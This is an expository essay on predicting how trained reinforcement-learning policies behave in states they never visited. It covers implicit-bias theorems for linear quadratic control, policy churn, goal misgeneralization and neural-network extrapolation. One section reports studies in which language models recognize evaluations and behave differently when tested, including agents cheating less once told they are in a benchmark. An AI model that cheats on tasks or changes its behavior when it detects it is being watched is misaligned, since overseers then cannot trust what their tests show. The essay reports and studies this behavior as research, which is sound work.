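# Predicting a trained policy's behavior in states it never visited

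## What training fixes and what it leaves open

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries out actions and gradually shifts toward those that earned rewards. This produces a *policy*, a rule that maps the current situation to an action. The policy is nowadays usually a neural network, and control theory calls it a controller. Training takes the policy through only some situations, and the rewards bear directly only on those. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) points out that training often starts from a handful of initial conditions, while a controller used in a factory, a robot or a car will probably meet conditions far outside them. Can anyone predict what the policy will do there, and what would they need to know?

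### A robot in a corridor

A toy example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A robot on this floor plan moves one cell at a time, either north, south, east or west. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

```
         [L]
 [1] [2] [3] [4] [D]
```

Each training episode begins in cell 1 and ends at the charging dock, D. The ledge, L, is a step higher than the corridor, so the robot could roll down from it into cell 3 but cannot climb up to it. A *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, which in this example is just the robot's cell. The robot receives a *reward* of 1 for the move that reaches the dock and 0 for every other move. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. Its *return* is the sum of those rewards, each multiplied by a *discount factor*, say 0.9, for every step of delay. The direct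 route takes four moves, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected return. The simplest policy they can work on is a lookup table with four numbers for each cell, one per direction. A function called the softmax turns the four numbers into probabilities: it exponentiates each and divides by the sum. If all four are zero, each direction has a probability of 25%. For such a table, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, derive this gradient:

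∂V/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · Adv(s,a) / (1 − γ)

V is the expected return, θ(s,a) the table's entry for action a in state s, π(a|s) the current probability of that action, and γ the discount factor. Adv(s,a), the advantage, measures how much better it is to take action a in state s than to follow the current policy. d(s) is the (discounted) share of its time that the policy spends in state s. For the ledge, d(s) is zero throughout training, so the product is zero however good or bad an action would be there, and the four entries never change. If placed on the ledge, the trained robot picks each direction with a probability of 25%, just as it would have before training. If the programmer had initially filled the table with random numbers, the robot would still have the random preference those numbers gave it on the ledge.

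In practice a program estimates the gradient from sampled trajectories, so a cell that the robot could have reached but didn't gets no update either. Cells it rarely reaches tend to get very small updates. Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on such a table converges to the best policy in every state, assuming that an episode can begin in every state. They leave open whether the result holds without that assumption.

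The zero gradient at unvisited states also depends on using the plain reward objective. Agarwal and colleagues analyze a variant that adds a penalty on low action probabilities, averaged over all states, visited or not. With that penalty, the ledge's action probabilities would drift toward 25% each, whatever their starting values. They also analyze the natural policy gradient, which rescales the steps so that d(s) drops out and the policy learns as fast in rare states as in common ones, but this analysis does not cover states that no episode can reach.

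### What shared parameters change

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update that makes "east" more likely in cell 2 generally changes the action probabilities on the ledge too. Because the policy never visits the ledge during training, no reward from there corrects those changes.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how large such side effects can be. Their agents played Atari games by estimating the value of each action and taking the highest. In one agent, a single update computed from 32 remembered transitions changed the top-ranked action in about 9% of states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. The effect dropped sharply when a linear function replaced deep learning. The result applies only partly to the robot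 on the ledge, because the researchers checked states the agents had already visited, and because an agent that ranks actions by value can switch actions when two close estimates change slightly. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) also applies the term "churn" to policy networks, meaning unexpected changes in the output for states outside the current batch.

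So training changes the action probabilities at the ledge, but the rewards do not determine what they become. Suppose one training run produces a network that amounts to the rule "go east", and another produces one that amounts to "take the shortest way to the dock". In the corridor, both rules lead to the same actions.

| Policy after training | In cells 1 to 4 | On the ledge | Expected return from the ledge |
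|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, entries starting at zero | east | each direction 25% | 0.62 |
| "Go east" | east | east, into the wall, forever | 0 |
| "Shortest way to the dock" | east | south | 0.81 |

A training objective is *underdetermined* when several policies satisfy it equally well but act differently outside the training situations. Razin and colleagues study a linear control problem in which infinitely many controllers reach the minimum training cost. These controllers agree on the starting states used in training but differ arbitrarily in directions that those states do not span. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a more general lemma about goals. If the training situations fit both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal elsewhere. The lemma shows that this is possible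 but does not estimate how likely it is.

The optimizer, the architecture, the initial weights, and the selection and order of the data determine which of the policies that fit the training data is learned. Together, these influences are called *inductive bias*. The part that comes from the optimizer's path, without an explicit term in the objective, is called *implicit bias*. Behavior in unvisited states can be predicted only if inductive bias is regular enough to study.

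### New in what way?

No training episode began in cell 3, so it is an *unseen initial state* for the trained robot. But every successful episode passed through it, and the policy received many updates there, so good behavior from cell 3 is not evidence of extrapolation. Evidence of extrapolation would be good behavior from a state that training never visited, such as the ledge.

Outsiders often cannot tell these cases apart, because without access to the training episodes they cannot rule out that the agent met a supposedly new state during training. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) make this point and therefore sort states by what the agent could have encountered. On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its finished policy, off-policy states are those only some other policy would reach, and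 unreachable states, like the ledge, are those no policy reaches from the permitted starts. They add that a lookup-table agent that explored enough could do well in every reachable state, but most observers would still not say that it generalizes.

A state can also become unfamiliar because the agent stopped going there. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a maze whose first cell shows a green or a purple signal, with a goal of each color at the far end. The agent has to reach the goal that matches the signal. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, its location reveals the color, and the policy can ignore the signal. When Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, the agents slipped from one path onto the other and could no longer choose the right goal. They call this *policy confounding*. The agent's own habitual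 trajectories create a correlation that the policy comes to rely on, and the policy fails off those trajectories. The detours were possible, and even probable, in the original maze, so the agents may well have met them while still exploring. Having visited a state early in training apparently gives less assurance about the policy's behavior there than having visited it near the end.

*Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar trajectories within one environment from changes to the environment's rewards, observations or dynamics. Moving the robot's dock to the west end of the corridor would be a change to the environment.

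The distinction between a new environment and a new state depends partly on how one defines the environment. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the observation contains everything that affects rewards and movement, one can treat all variants of an environment as a single large system, in which a new variant is a new starting state. In the paper's example, a grid of four rooms, the agent receives an image that shows the doorways and the goal, so an unfamiliar floor plan is an unfamiliar first image. Treating the floor plans as one system does not make a new one reachable from those used in training. If no sequence of moves leads to it from them, the policy has never visited any of its states.

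### Action, return and goal

We can try to predict a policy's exact action, its return, or the goal its behavior seems to serve, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. On the ledge, nobody can predict the lookup-table robot's next move correctly more than one time in four. But its average return of 0.62 is easy to work out, because a move south, whenever it happens, puts the robot back in cells it visited in training. If the dock is moved to the west end and the robot starts in cell 3, it will almost certainly head east as before, because the table depends only on the cell, and its return will be close to zero.

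A statement about a robot's goal, such as "it heads for the east end", is more useful than a list of actions because it covers many states. It is also riskier, because "it heads for the dock" fits the same training record if the dock was always at the east end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioral objective, which is the reward the agent appears to optimize in the new environment. A robot that flails and a robot that competently pursues the wrong goal can both earn a low return, so the return alone doesn't distinguish them. The paper calls the second case goal misgeneralization.

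### Forecasting from the recipe and from the network

The *training recipe* consists of the data, the rewards, the order of the stages, the architecture and the algorithm, all of which are known before training starts. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict behavior from a description of this recipe alone. They train agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, then place them in mazes with two objects in combinations that training did not include. The task is to predict how often each agent will reach one object first, the other first, or neither. They note that the training objective does not constrain these choices. Such a forecast is valuable because it can be made early enough to change the recipe.

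A more direct method is to build the state, or at least the observation it would produce, feed it to the finished network, and look at the action. The corridor has only five cells, so trying them all answers every question about the robot's actions.

Large systems have too many states to test them all. A language model may behave safely in a small test and then process billions of requests. If one request in a million draws a dangerous answer, a test with 1,000 requests will miss the problem 99.9% of the time, but a billion requests will produce about a thousand dangerous answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of the unwanted behavior for each test request, then extrapolates how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Its forecasts cover up to about 1,000 times as many requests as were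 tested. The method extrapolates to a larger number of requests, and it offers no obvious help with kinds of requests missing from the test sample.

Other states cannot be set up for testing. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of an Atari game to put agents into positions that ordinary play cannot produce. But a game is about the easiest thing to simulate, and no simulator of that quality exists for a financial panic or a month of unsupervised work inside a real company.

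A staged state may also differ from the real one because it is a test, and language models can often recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Their score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn test transcript as more test-like than a randomly drawn real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The study measured whether models can recognize tests, and a model that can may still not behave differently during one.

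It is less clear whether models act on the knowledge that they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's objective both changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

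*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, that suggests a stronger effect in one recent model. The experiment used a task that tempts agents to cheat, and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. The result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line reveals what the benchmark measures as well as that the environment is part of one.

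*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes evaluation awareness as the blind spot of any instrument that relies on behavior. Even a consistent policy can act differently when tested, because signs of a test are part of the state. Querying the policy during a test therefore shows what it does in the test state, which may differ from what it does in the state we want to predict.

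### When a prediction counts

A claim about a policy's behavior counts as a prediction only if the forecaster made it without seeing the outcome, and it is useful only if it beats a simple baseline. Explaining that the robot had learned to go east is easy once it is stuck against the wall of the ledge, but that explanation is not a prediction because it relies on the outcome.

Brown and Young's procedure meets both conditions. They fit their model on three quarters of the training pipelines and test it on the rest, so the model has data on how other agents turned out but not on the agents it predicts. In a harder version, they fit it on agents with one stage of training and predict outcomes for agents with two. They score the predictions by KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of outcomes is from the observed one and is zero for a perfect match. The baseline assigns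 equal probability to each of the three outcomes.

The right baseline varies with the problem. Razin and colleagues compare their trained controllers with one that fits the training states perfectly and does nothing in all other directions. A ratio of one means no extrapolation, and zero means perfect extrapolation. Langosco and colleagues, whose agents are supposed to collect a coin in a video game, work out how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if it couldn't see the coin. For a lookup table, the natural baseline is the starting probabilities, and no forecast can beat that baseline in the ledge example.

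## Theorems from linear control

A linear controller shares parameters between states in a much simpler way than a deep network does, so one can prove how training affects its behavior in states it never visited. Razin and colleagues did this for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. They describe their work as the first analysis of how far the implicit bias of policy gradient leads to good behavior from unseen initial states.

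### The problem and its assumptions

The state x is a list of D numbers, such as the position and speed of a cart. At each step the controller chooses an action u, which is another list of numbers, and the state changes to

x′ = Ax + Bu

The matrix A describes how the system moves without control, and B describes how the action affects it. The controller is a matrix K, and its action is u = Kx. Substituting this gives x′ = (A + BK)x, so every step multiplies the state by the same matrix.

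The controller is meant to bring the state to zero. An episode lasts H steps (the *horizon*), and its cost is the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all steps, including the start. The matrix Q sets the penalty for being away from zero, and R sets the penalty for acting. Training begins with K = 0 and uses gradient steps to lower the average cost over a fixed set of training starts.

Textbook analyses usually assume that every action costs something and that the training starts *span* the state space, meaning that every state is a weighted sum of them. Then only one controller minimizes the cost, and implicit bias has nothing to decide. Razin and colleagues change this with three assumptions:

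- R is zero, so actions are free.
- B is a square matrix of full rank, so a suitable action can move the state anywhere in one step.
- The training starts do not span the space.

For simplicity, they mostly take Q to be the identity matrix and B to be orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). The cost is then the state's squared distance from zero, summed over the episode.

When actions are unlimited and carry no penalty, the best action in any state moves the system to zero in one step. A controller K therefore minimizes the training cost exactly when (A + BK)x = 0 for every training start x. This condition does not constrain how K acts on states perpendicular to all the training starts.

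Razin and colleagues test a controller on a set of starts of length one, perpendicular to the training starts and to each other, that covers all the remaining directions. They use two measures. The *optimality measure* is the average squared distance from zero after one step, ‖(A + BK)x‖². The *cost measure* is the average cost of the whole episode minus the lowest achievable cost, so it also counts what happens after the first step. To get the ratios described earlier, they divide each measure by its value for the non-extrapolating baseline, which does nothing in these directions.

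### Why the gradient reaches only visited directions

The gradient of the cost with respect to K is a sum with one term for each state x that the controller acts on during training. Each term is a column vector times xᵀ, so its rows are multiples of xᵀ. Every row of the full gradient is therefore a weighted sum of visited states.

K starts at zero, and training only adds multiples of gradients to it, so at any point in training, every row of K is a weighted sum of the states visited so far. If a direction v is perpendicular to all of those states, then Kv = 0. This is the main part of Proposition 1 in the paper, and it holds for any learning rate, number of steps, B and cost matrix Q.

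In these directions, one can predict the controller's action exactly, but only trivially, because the controller does nothing and the system evolves under A alone. By the same argument, if training had started from a different K, the controller's output for v would still be the one given by that initial K. The policy's probabilities at the robot's ledge stayed at their starting values for the same reason.

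A linear controller learns more from each visit than a lookup table does. The robot in the corridor learns about a cell only by entering it, but a linear controller can behave well in states it never came near, as long as they lie in the span of the states it visited. If a state lies partly outside that span, the controller responds only to the part inside. Once the controller has visited D linearly independent states, where D is the dimension of the state space, the span includes every state.

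Training must visit a direction for the policy to behave well there, but Proposition 1 does not establish how well it will behave. It also does not guarantee that training will visit directions outside the span of the training starts. If A and B are both the identity matrix, training never leaves that span, whichever starts the designer picks. The only remedy in such a system is to add starts until they span the space.

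### A two-dimensional case by hand

Let D = 2, H = 2 and B = I, the identity. The only training start is e1 = (1, 0), and the test start is e2 = (0, 1).

Suppose first that A swaps the two coordinates. The untrained controller does nothing, so the first episode runs from e1 to e2 and back to e1, at a cost of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The lowest achievable cost is 1. The action at e1 influences both of the later states, while the action at e2 influences only the last one. The gradient is accordingly twice as large for the action at e1:

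gradient = 4 e2e1ᵀ + 2 e1e2ᵀ

Here e2e1ᵀ is the matrix that turns e1 into e2 and turns e2 into zero. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1/4 gives

K = −e2e1ᵀ − ½ e1e2ᵀ

From e1, the system would move to e2, but the controller subtracts e2, so the state becomes zero. The training cost is then at its minimum, and training stops. From e2, the system would move to e1, but the controller subtracts only half of e1, leaving ½e1. The baseline controller would leave all of e1, so the trained controller halves the error. Both measures use squared distances, so both ratios are 1/4.

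The other half of the error never goes away. The controller learned something about e2 only because, before training, it failed to stop at zero and passed through e2. Once it can handle e1, it never visits e2 again.

If A is the identity instead, the state stays at e1 for the whole episode under the untrained controller. Later controllers in training move the state only along the first axis, so no gradient involves e2 and the ratio is one.

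The result for the swap also depends on the learning rate, even when the system, the training start and the final training cost are the same. Let p be the fraction of the error that remains at e1 and q the fraction that remains at e2. Both start at 1, and the cost is 1 + p² + p²q². With infinitely small gradient steps, ln q + q²/2 always equals p²/2, so q² is about 0.57 when p reaches zero. This is more than twice the value of q² after a single large step.

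| System | Training | State after one step from e1 | State after one step from e2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | one step, rate 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 e1 | 0.25 |
| Swap | very small steps | 0 | 0.75 e1 | 0.57 |
| Swap | baseline controller | 0 | e1 | 1 |
| Identity | any rate that converges | 0 | e2 | 1 |

So even here, a forecaster who knows only the system and the initial state used in training can predict whether the controller will improve at e2, but not by how much.

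### More dimensions and longer episodes

The swap is the smallest member of a family of "shift" systems, in which A sends e1 to e2, e2 to e3, and so on until the last axis returns to e1. Razin and colleagues train on e1 alone, with a horizon H that is a multiple of D and a learning rate of 1/(H²/D + H). A single step again minimizes the training cost, and both ratios satisfy

ratio ≤ 4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

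For D = H = 2 this gives 1/4, which matches the calculation by hand. For D = 5 the bound is 0.64 with a horizon of 5 and about 0.03 with a horizon of 45. The bound is conservative because it treats every direction as the worst one. The paper's exact formula for the trained K gives an optimality ratio of 0.30 for D = H = 5.

Longer episodes improve extrapolation because they make the influence of different actions more equal. The first action of an episode influences H later states, the second influences H − 1, and so on. These numbers are nearly equal in a long episode but differ a lot in a short one, where a gradient step that fully corrects e1 corrects the last axis only a little. Extrapolation becomes perfect as H grows without limit.

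The cost function can also even out the credit. Suppose the cost counts only the distance along the first axis. In the two-dimensional swap, the part of the cost that the controller can influence is then p²q². This is symmetric in the two errors, and one step with a learning rate of 1/2 removes both. Razin and colleagues prove the same for any D. So what the designer penalizes affects behavior at starts that training did not use, even when it doesn't change what the controller should do at the training start.

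### Why the smallest controller does not win

In linear regression with more unknowns than data points, many solutions fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This follows from a span argument like the one above. The learned weights are a weighted sum of the data points, and the perfect fit with the smallest norm is the only one that has that form.

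In control, however, the controller with the smallest norm that solves the training starts is the non-extrapolating baseline, not the trained controller. In the swap example, the baseline has a squared norm of 1, and the trained controller has 1.25. In the general shift system, the gap in squared norm grows at least in proportion to D.

A regression data set exists before training begins, but in control, early versions of the controller produce part of the data by visiting states that the final version would never enter. The rows of K are weighted sums of all the states visited during training, so K need not be the smallest solution. Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimizes some other measure of complexity.

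The minimum-norm rule does reappear in a related setting. *Data-Driven Continuous-Time LQR* (2026) uses a different parameter matrix, G, and adds a penalty that selects the unique minimum-norm solution. It also cites an earlier theorem for discrete-time systems, which shows that gradient descent that projects each step onto the permitted set regularizes the solution without such a penalty, provided that G starts in the right subspace. To predict which solution a linear controller trained by gradient descent will reach, we evidently also need to know its parameterization and starting point.

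### Typical systems

The shift system promotes exploration, while the identity system prevents it. Razin and colleagues study what happens in between by drawing every entry of A at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D. For such a matrix, the first D states of an uncontrolled trajectory span the whole space with probability one, so if the episode is long enough, Proposition 1 does not rule out extrapolation to any unseen state.

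Their Theorem 1 concerns a single gradient step from K = 0. Averaged over the random systems, the optimality measure after that step, divided by the baseline's average, is at most

1 − η H(H − 1) / D

where η is the learning rate. So training from one start improves behavior in the other directions on average.

The guaranteed improvement is tiny because the theorem only allows learning rates up to 1/(4DH(H − 1)(4H − 1)!!), where the double exclamation mark means the product of all odd numbers up to 4H − 1. For D = H = 5, that product is about 655 million, and the largest permitted rate guarantees an improvement of about one part in 65 billion. A second version applies to individual systems rather than to the average, but it requires a very high dimension. With one training start, a horizon of only 2 and 90% confidence, D must be at least 12,601.

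The theorem also does not cover the cost measure, later gradient steps, or matrices drawn from other distributions. Its proof uses tools from random matrix theory and topology, and Razin and colleagues expect that better proofs could relax these limits. So far, the theorem establishes the direction of the effect, and measuring its size requires experiments.

They ran such experiments with D = H = 5, training on one or more of the axes and testing on the rest. Each run took 100,000 gradient steps, at a learning rate far above what Theorem 1 permits, and reached almost exactly the minimum training cost. Over 20 runs per setting, the identity system did not extrapolate, while the shift and random systems extrapolated substantially but never perfectly. The theory does not explain why random systems often did worse than the shift system, or why they did considerably better when B and Q were random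 too.

Raising the horizon from 5 to 8 improved extrapolation, as the formula for the shift system predicts. But with horizons much longer than 8, training became unstable and no longer worked consistently. The limit in which extrapolation becomes perfect may be hard to approach in practice.

### A pendulum and a quadcopter

Razin and colleagues then tested whether the pattern also holds for nonlinear systems with neural network controllers. An untrained network outputs near-zero control signals, so the pendulum or quadcopter falls in the first episodes. They reasoned that falling explores low states, so the trained controller should be able to handle initial states lower than those used in training.

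The controller had to swing the pendulum upright and keep it there. Training used two starting states, one half a radian (about 29 degrees) to each side of upright. The test used five starting states much further down, including one in which the pendulum hung straight down at rest. From all five, the controller brought the pendulum almost to rest within 0.04 radians of upright.

To show that the training starts did not force this outcome, the researchers trained another network with an extra term in the objective that rewarded it for steering the pendulum from the test starts to the hanging position. This network handled the two training starts as well as the ordinary one did, but it left the pendulum hanging from every test start. Performing well from the training starts therefore does not rule out failure from the test starts. Some feature of the network, the optimizer or the trajectories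 must explain why ordinary training avoided this failure. The experiment does not show how often such failures arise in ordinary training, because this network was trained to fail.

The quadcopter results are more mixed. The state has 12 numbers, the controller sets the speed of four motors, and the target is to hover at a height of 1 meter. Training used seven starts between 0.75 and 1.25 meters up, and the first test used five starts at 0.5 meters. The paper describes the extrapolation as near-perfect, which fits the average cost better than it fits every flight. A second experiment repeated the training and added test starts at 0.25 meters, so the paper's appendix lists final heights for two controllers from the same recipe:

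| Test start, 0.5 m high | Final height, first controller | Final height, second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Directly below the target | 1.00 m | 1.02 m |
| 0.25 m in the +x direction | 1.02 m | 0.64 m |
| 0.25 m in the +y direction | 1.04 m | 1.01 m |
| 0.25 m in the −x direction | 0.50 m | 0.91 m |
| 0.25 m in the −y direction | 0.88 m | 0.51 m |

After one simulated second, the first controller had failed from the −x start, with the quadcopter dropping at about 3 meters per second. The second did much better from that start but failed from the −y start. An observer who knew the recipe could have predicted that most of these flights would go well, but apparently not which ones would go badly. From the added starts at 0.25 meters, the quadcopter ended all five flights moving downward at 1.4 to 3.1 meters per second. Razin and colleagues conclude that extrapolation weakens with distance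 from the training starts.

The ratio between a trained controller and the baseline is also easier to keep low in these tests than in the linear ones. The linear baseline does nothing in the new directions, whereas the quadcopter baseline actively flies to the ground, so even a controller that only hovered at its starting height would have a ratio well below one.

A further experiment casts doubt on this explanation. Razin and colleagues trained a controller from four starts half a meter to each side of the center, plus the target itself, and tested it at other horizontal distances up to 1.25 meters. A falling quadcopter does not drift that far sideways, so falling explores none of these positions. Yet all five test flights ended within 20 centimeters of the target position, though still moving at 0.9 to 3.6 meters per second. The fastest had begun in the middle of the four outer training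 starts, where one would expect the controller to do best. They take the result as a sign that nonlinear systems need a better definition of exploration. Another possibility is that much of the result came from how the network itself extends a function beyond its data.

### Sampled gradients and costly actions

The theorems assume that the trainer knows A and B and can compute the gradient exactly. Most reinforcement learning has to estimate the gradient from trials, and the policy usually adds random noise to its actions to explore. Razin and colleagues leave this case to future work, but part of the answer follows from their setup. Because B has full rank, random noise in the actions pushes the state in every direction, even in the identity system. With a horizon of at least two steps, the expected training cost then includes errors in every direction, and only the perfectly extrapolating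 controller minimizes it. In principle, this noise therefore removes the underdetermination, but how quickly training corrects errors in directions with little noise is a separate question.

*Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments* (2025) gives related advice for a different training method, one that learns from a fixed reference controller's trajectories. It recommends a reference controller, possibly randomized, that explores the space well, because this encourages learned controllers that perform well from a variety of starting states.

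Penalizing actions can have the same effect as noise. Razin and colleagues consider the shift system with R = I and an unlimited horizon. The optimal controller no longer sends the state to zero in one step, because that would take too large an action. It cancels about 62% of the movement at each step, so the state shrinks as it passes along all the axes. The optimal trajectory from e1 therefore spans the space. An optimal controller must act correctly at every state on that trajectory, which determines K completely. In a finite-horizon version, the researchers started training from widely different random controllers, and the results differed by less than 0.00003.

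In the identity system, the optimal trajectory from e1 stays on the first axis even with a penalty on actions, so infinitely many controllers remain optimal.

When actions aren't penalized, the controller visits the other axes only early in training, while it is still bad at its task, and what it learns there is a by-product that depends on the learning rate. With a penalty on actions, even the fully trained controller keeps visiting those axes, and training on the objective keeps correcting its behavior there. A forecaster can then work out the behavior from the objective alone, without a theory of implicit bias. Since real motors use energy and most control designs penalize effort, the underdetermined problem is a special case, though similar problems arise in practice, such as *deadbeat control*, in which the goal is to reach zero in as few steps as possible.

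Razin and colleagues suggest preferring training starts from which the system explores a lot, but they do not offer a method for finding them. They also note that deep reinforcement learning often performs badly from new starts in practice, which their successful examples do not contradict.

### Neural controllers in later work

Some later papers keep the linear system but replace the controller with a neural network. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025) summarizes work on the mildest version of this change, a network without nonlinear units, in which the controller is a product of several matrices instead of one. Such a network can still compute only linear controllers, yet gradient search converges faster, in a certain sense, than with a single matrix. The result concerns training speed and not unseen starting states, but it illustrates that the same controller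 can be parameterized in several ways and that training follows a different path in each.

Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe add the nonlinearity in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026). Their state is a single number, and their network has one layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. The network therefore reduces to two numbers, a gain K1 for positive states and a gain K2 for negative ones. They prove that, with suitable step sizes and starting weights, a wide enough network very probably keeps the system stable throughout training and converges to the optimal controller. The proof assumes exact gradients, a positive penalty on actions, an initial controller that stabilizes the system, and training that includes starting states on both sides of zero.

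That last assumption matters for unvisited states. In Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe's formula, the gradient for each gain contains a factor that measures how much of the trajectory lies on that gain's side of zero. If all training starts were positive and the state never changed sign, the factor for K2 would be zero, and K2 would keep its starting value unless an update flipped the sign of some unit's input weight. A linear controller would not have this problem, because a single nonzero start determines K and therefore the action at every negative state. Visiting a spanning set of states is thus no longer enough for a ReLU network, since the positive states already span the line.

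The same paper shows that training the network's weights is not equivalent to training the two gains directly, because how far a gain moves in one training step depends on the weights that produce it. Two networks that behave identically in every state can therefore respond differently to the same further training, and a forecaster who has only watched their behavior could not tell them apart.

*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) studies recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The networks are trained to push a mass to a target position and bring it to rest. As in the work of Razin and colleagues, the training objective doesn't penalize actions, but here the network receives only the mass's position and has to infer its speed.

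One network learned in *closed loop*, where its own actions moved the mass and so determined what it saw next. An identical network learned in *open loop*, by imitating a trained teacher's outputs on random inputs. The imitator's error on its training data fell, but at one stage its performance on the task collapsed. It later recovered, while the imitation error improved only slightly. A good fit to the teacher therefore poorly predicted the imitator's behavior in the states its own mistakes led to. The theorem about visited directions covers controllers that train on their own trajectories, so it does not apply to this imitator.

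The closed-loop network learned in three stages. It first learned to push back in proportion to the distance from the target, which quickly reduced the loss within the 50-step training episodes. But this policy makes the mass oscillate more and more widely, so it fails if the episode continues. The loss then plateaued for a long time while the network built up an internal estimate of the speed, until the combined system of network and mass became stable. In the last stage, the movements became fast and smooth.

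Ger and Barak explain the plateau as a conflict between control over the next few steps and long-run stability. When they started networks from the same point and varied only the episode length, short episodes pushed the system away from stability and long ones pushed it toward stability. Their mathematical analysis simplifies the network to a linear one with very simple internal connections and uses directly computed gradients. The early controller fails even from a familiar start, because the episode runs longer than any in training and the mass reaches unfamiliar states.

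## How neural networks extend a function beyond their data

Razin and colleagues' quadcopter may have flown back from unexplored sideways positions because of how its network extended the function it had learned, from states to actions, beyond its data. Networks tend to extend functions in regular ways. Most research on this concerns *supervised learning*, in which a fixed set of examples pairs each input with the correct output. Supervised learning is simpler than policy gradient, but some of the results depend only on the architecture and so hold for policies too.

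### Straight lines

A ReLU in the first layer outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input and training sets the weights w and the bias b. If the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, so that x = tv with t growing, then w·x + b is linear in t and changes sign at most once. After any sign change, the unit outputs either zero or a linear function of t. A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of these units' outputs, so it is exactly linear in t beyond the last sign change.

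Three units are enough to show this:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

This network matches x² exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and between those points it is never off by more than 0.25.

| Input | x² | Network |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 |

Beyond 2, all three units are on and the slope stays at 5. Below zero, all three are off.

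Deeper ReLU networks also become linear along every ray eventually, whatever method trained them. But the last switch could be far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove how soon the output becomes nearly linear in an idealized case. Their network has two layers, is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and learns by infinitely small gradient steps on the squared error. In this limit, the *neural tangent kernel regime*, training amounts to linear regression on a fixed, infinite set of features, and it finds the fit with the smallest norm. Xu and colleagues show that for any h > 0

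[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β(v) as t grows

The slope β(v) depends on the direction v and the training data. The left side comes within ε of β(v) once t is on the order of 1/ε, because the share of units that switch beyond distance t shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

In finite networks, the output became linear almost as soon as the input left the training range. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the outputs along thousands of random directions, and R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was always above 0.99. The pattern held for various depths, widths and learning rates.

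In the infinite-width limit, one can even write down the whole learned function in advance. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, start from this known result:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

X and Y are the training inputs and outputs, and f₀ is the untrained network. The kernel Θ measures how much a training update at one input changes the output at another, and it depends only on the architecture. Since f₀ averages zero over random starting weights, the architecture and the data determine the trained network's average output at every input, including inputs far from the data. A single network deviates from that average because part of its random starting function remains after training, much as the lookup-table robot kept its starting probabilities on the ledge.

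This would be an almost ideal way to forecast behavior from a training recipe. But in real networks the features change during training, and in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data and has no correct outputs to fit. A ReLU policy network still eventually follows a straight line because of its architecture, but the formula for the line's slope does not apply.

### When the straight line is correct

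If the target function is linear, a straight line is the right continuation, provided that the network has learned the right one. Xu and colleagues prove that the idealized two-layer network can recover the target exactly everywhere from 2d examples in d dimensions, consisting of d mutually perpendicular inputs and their negatives. An ordinary linear model would need only d independent examples. The ReLU network needs the negatives because it can have a different slope on each side of zero. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe's proof requires starting states on both sides for the same reason.

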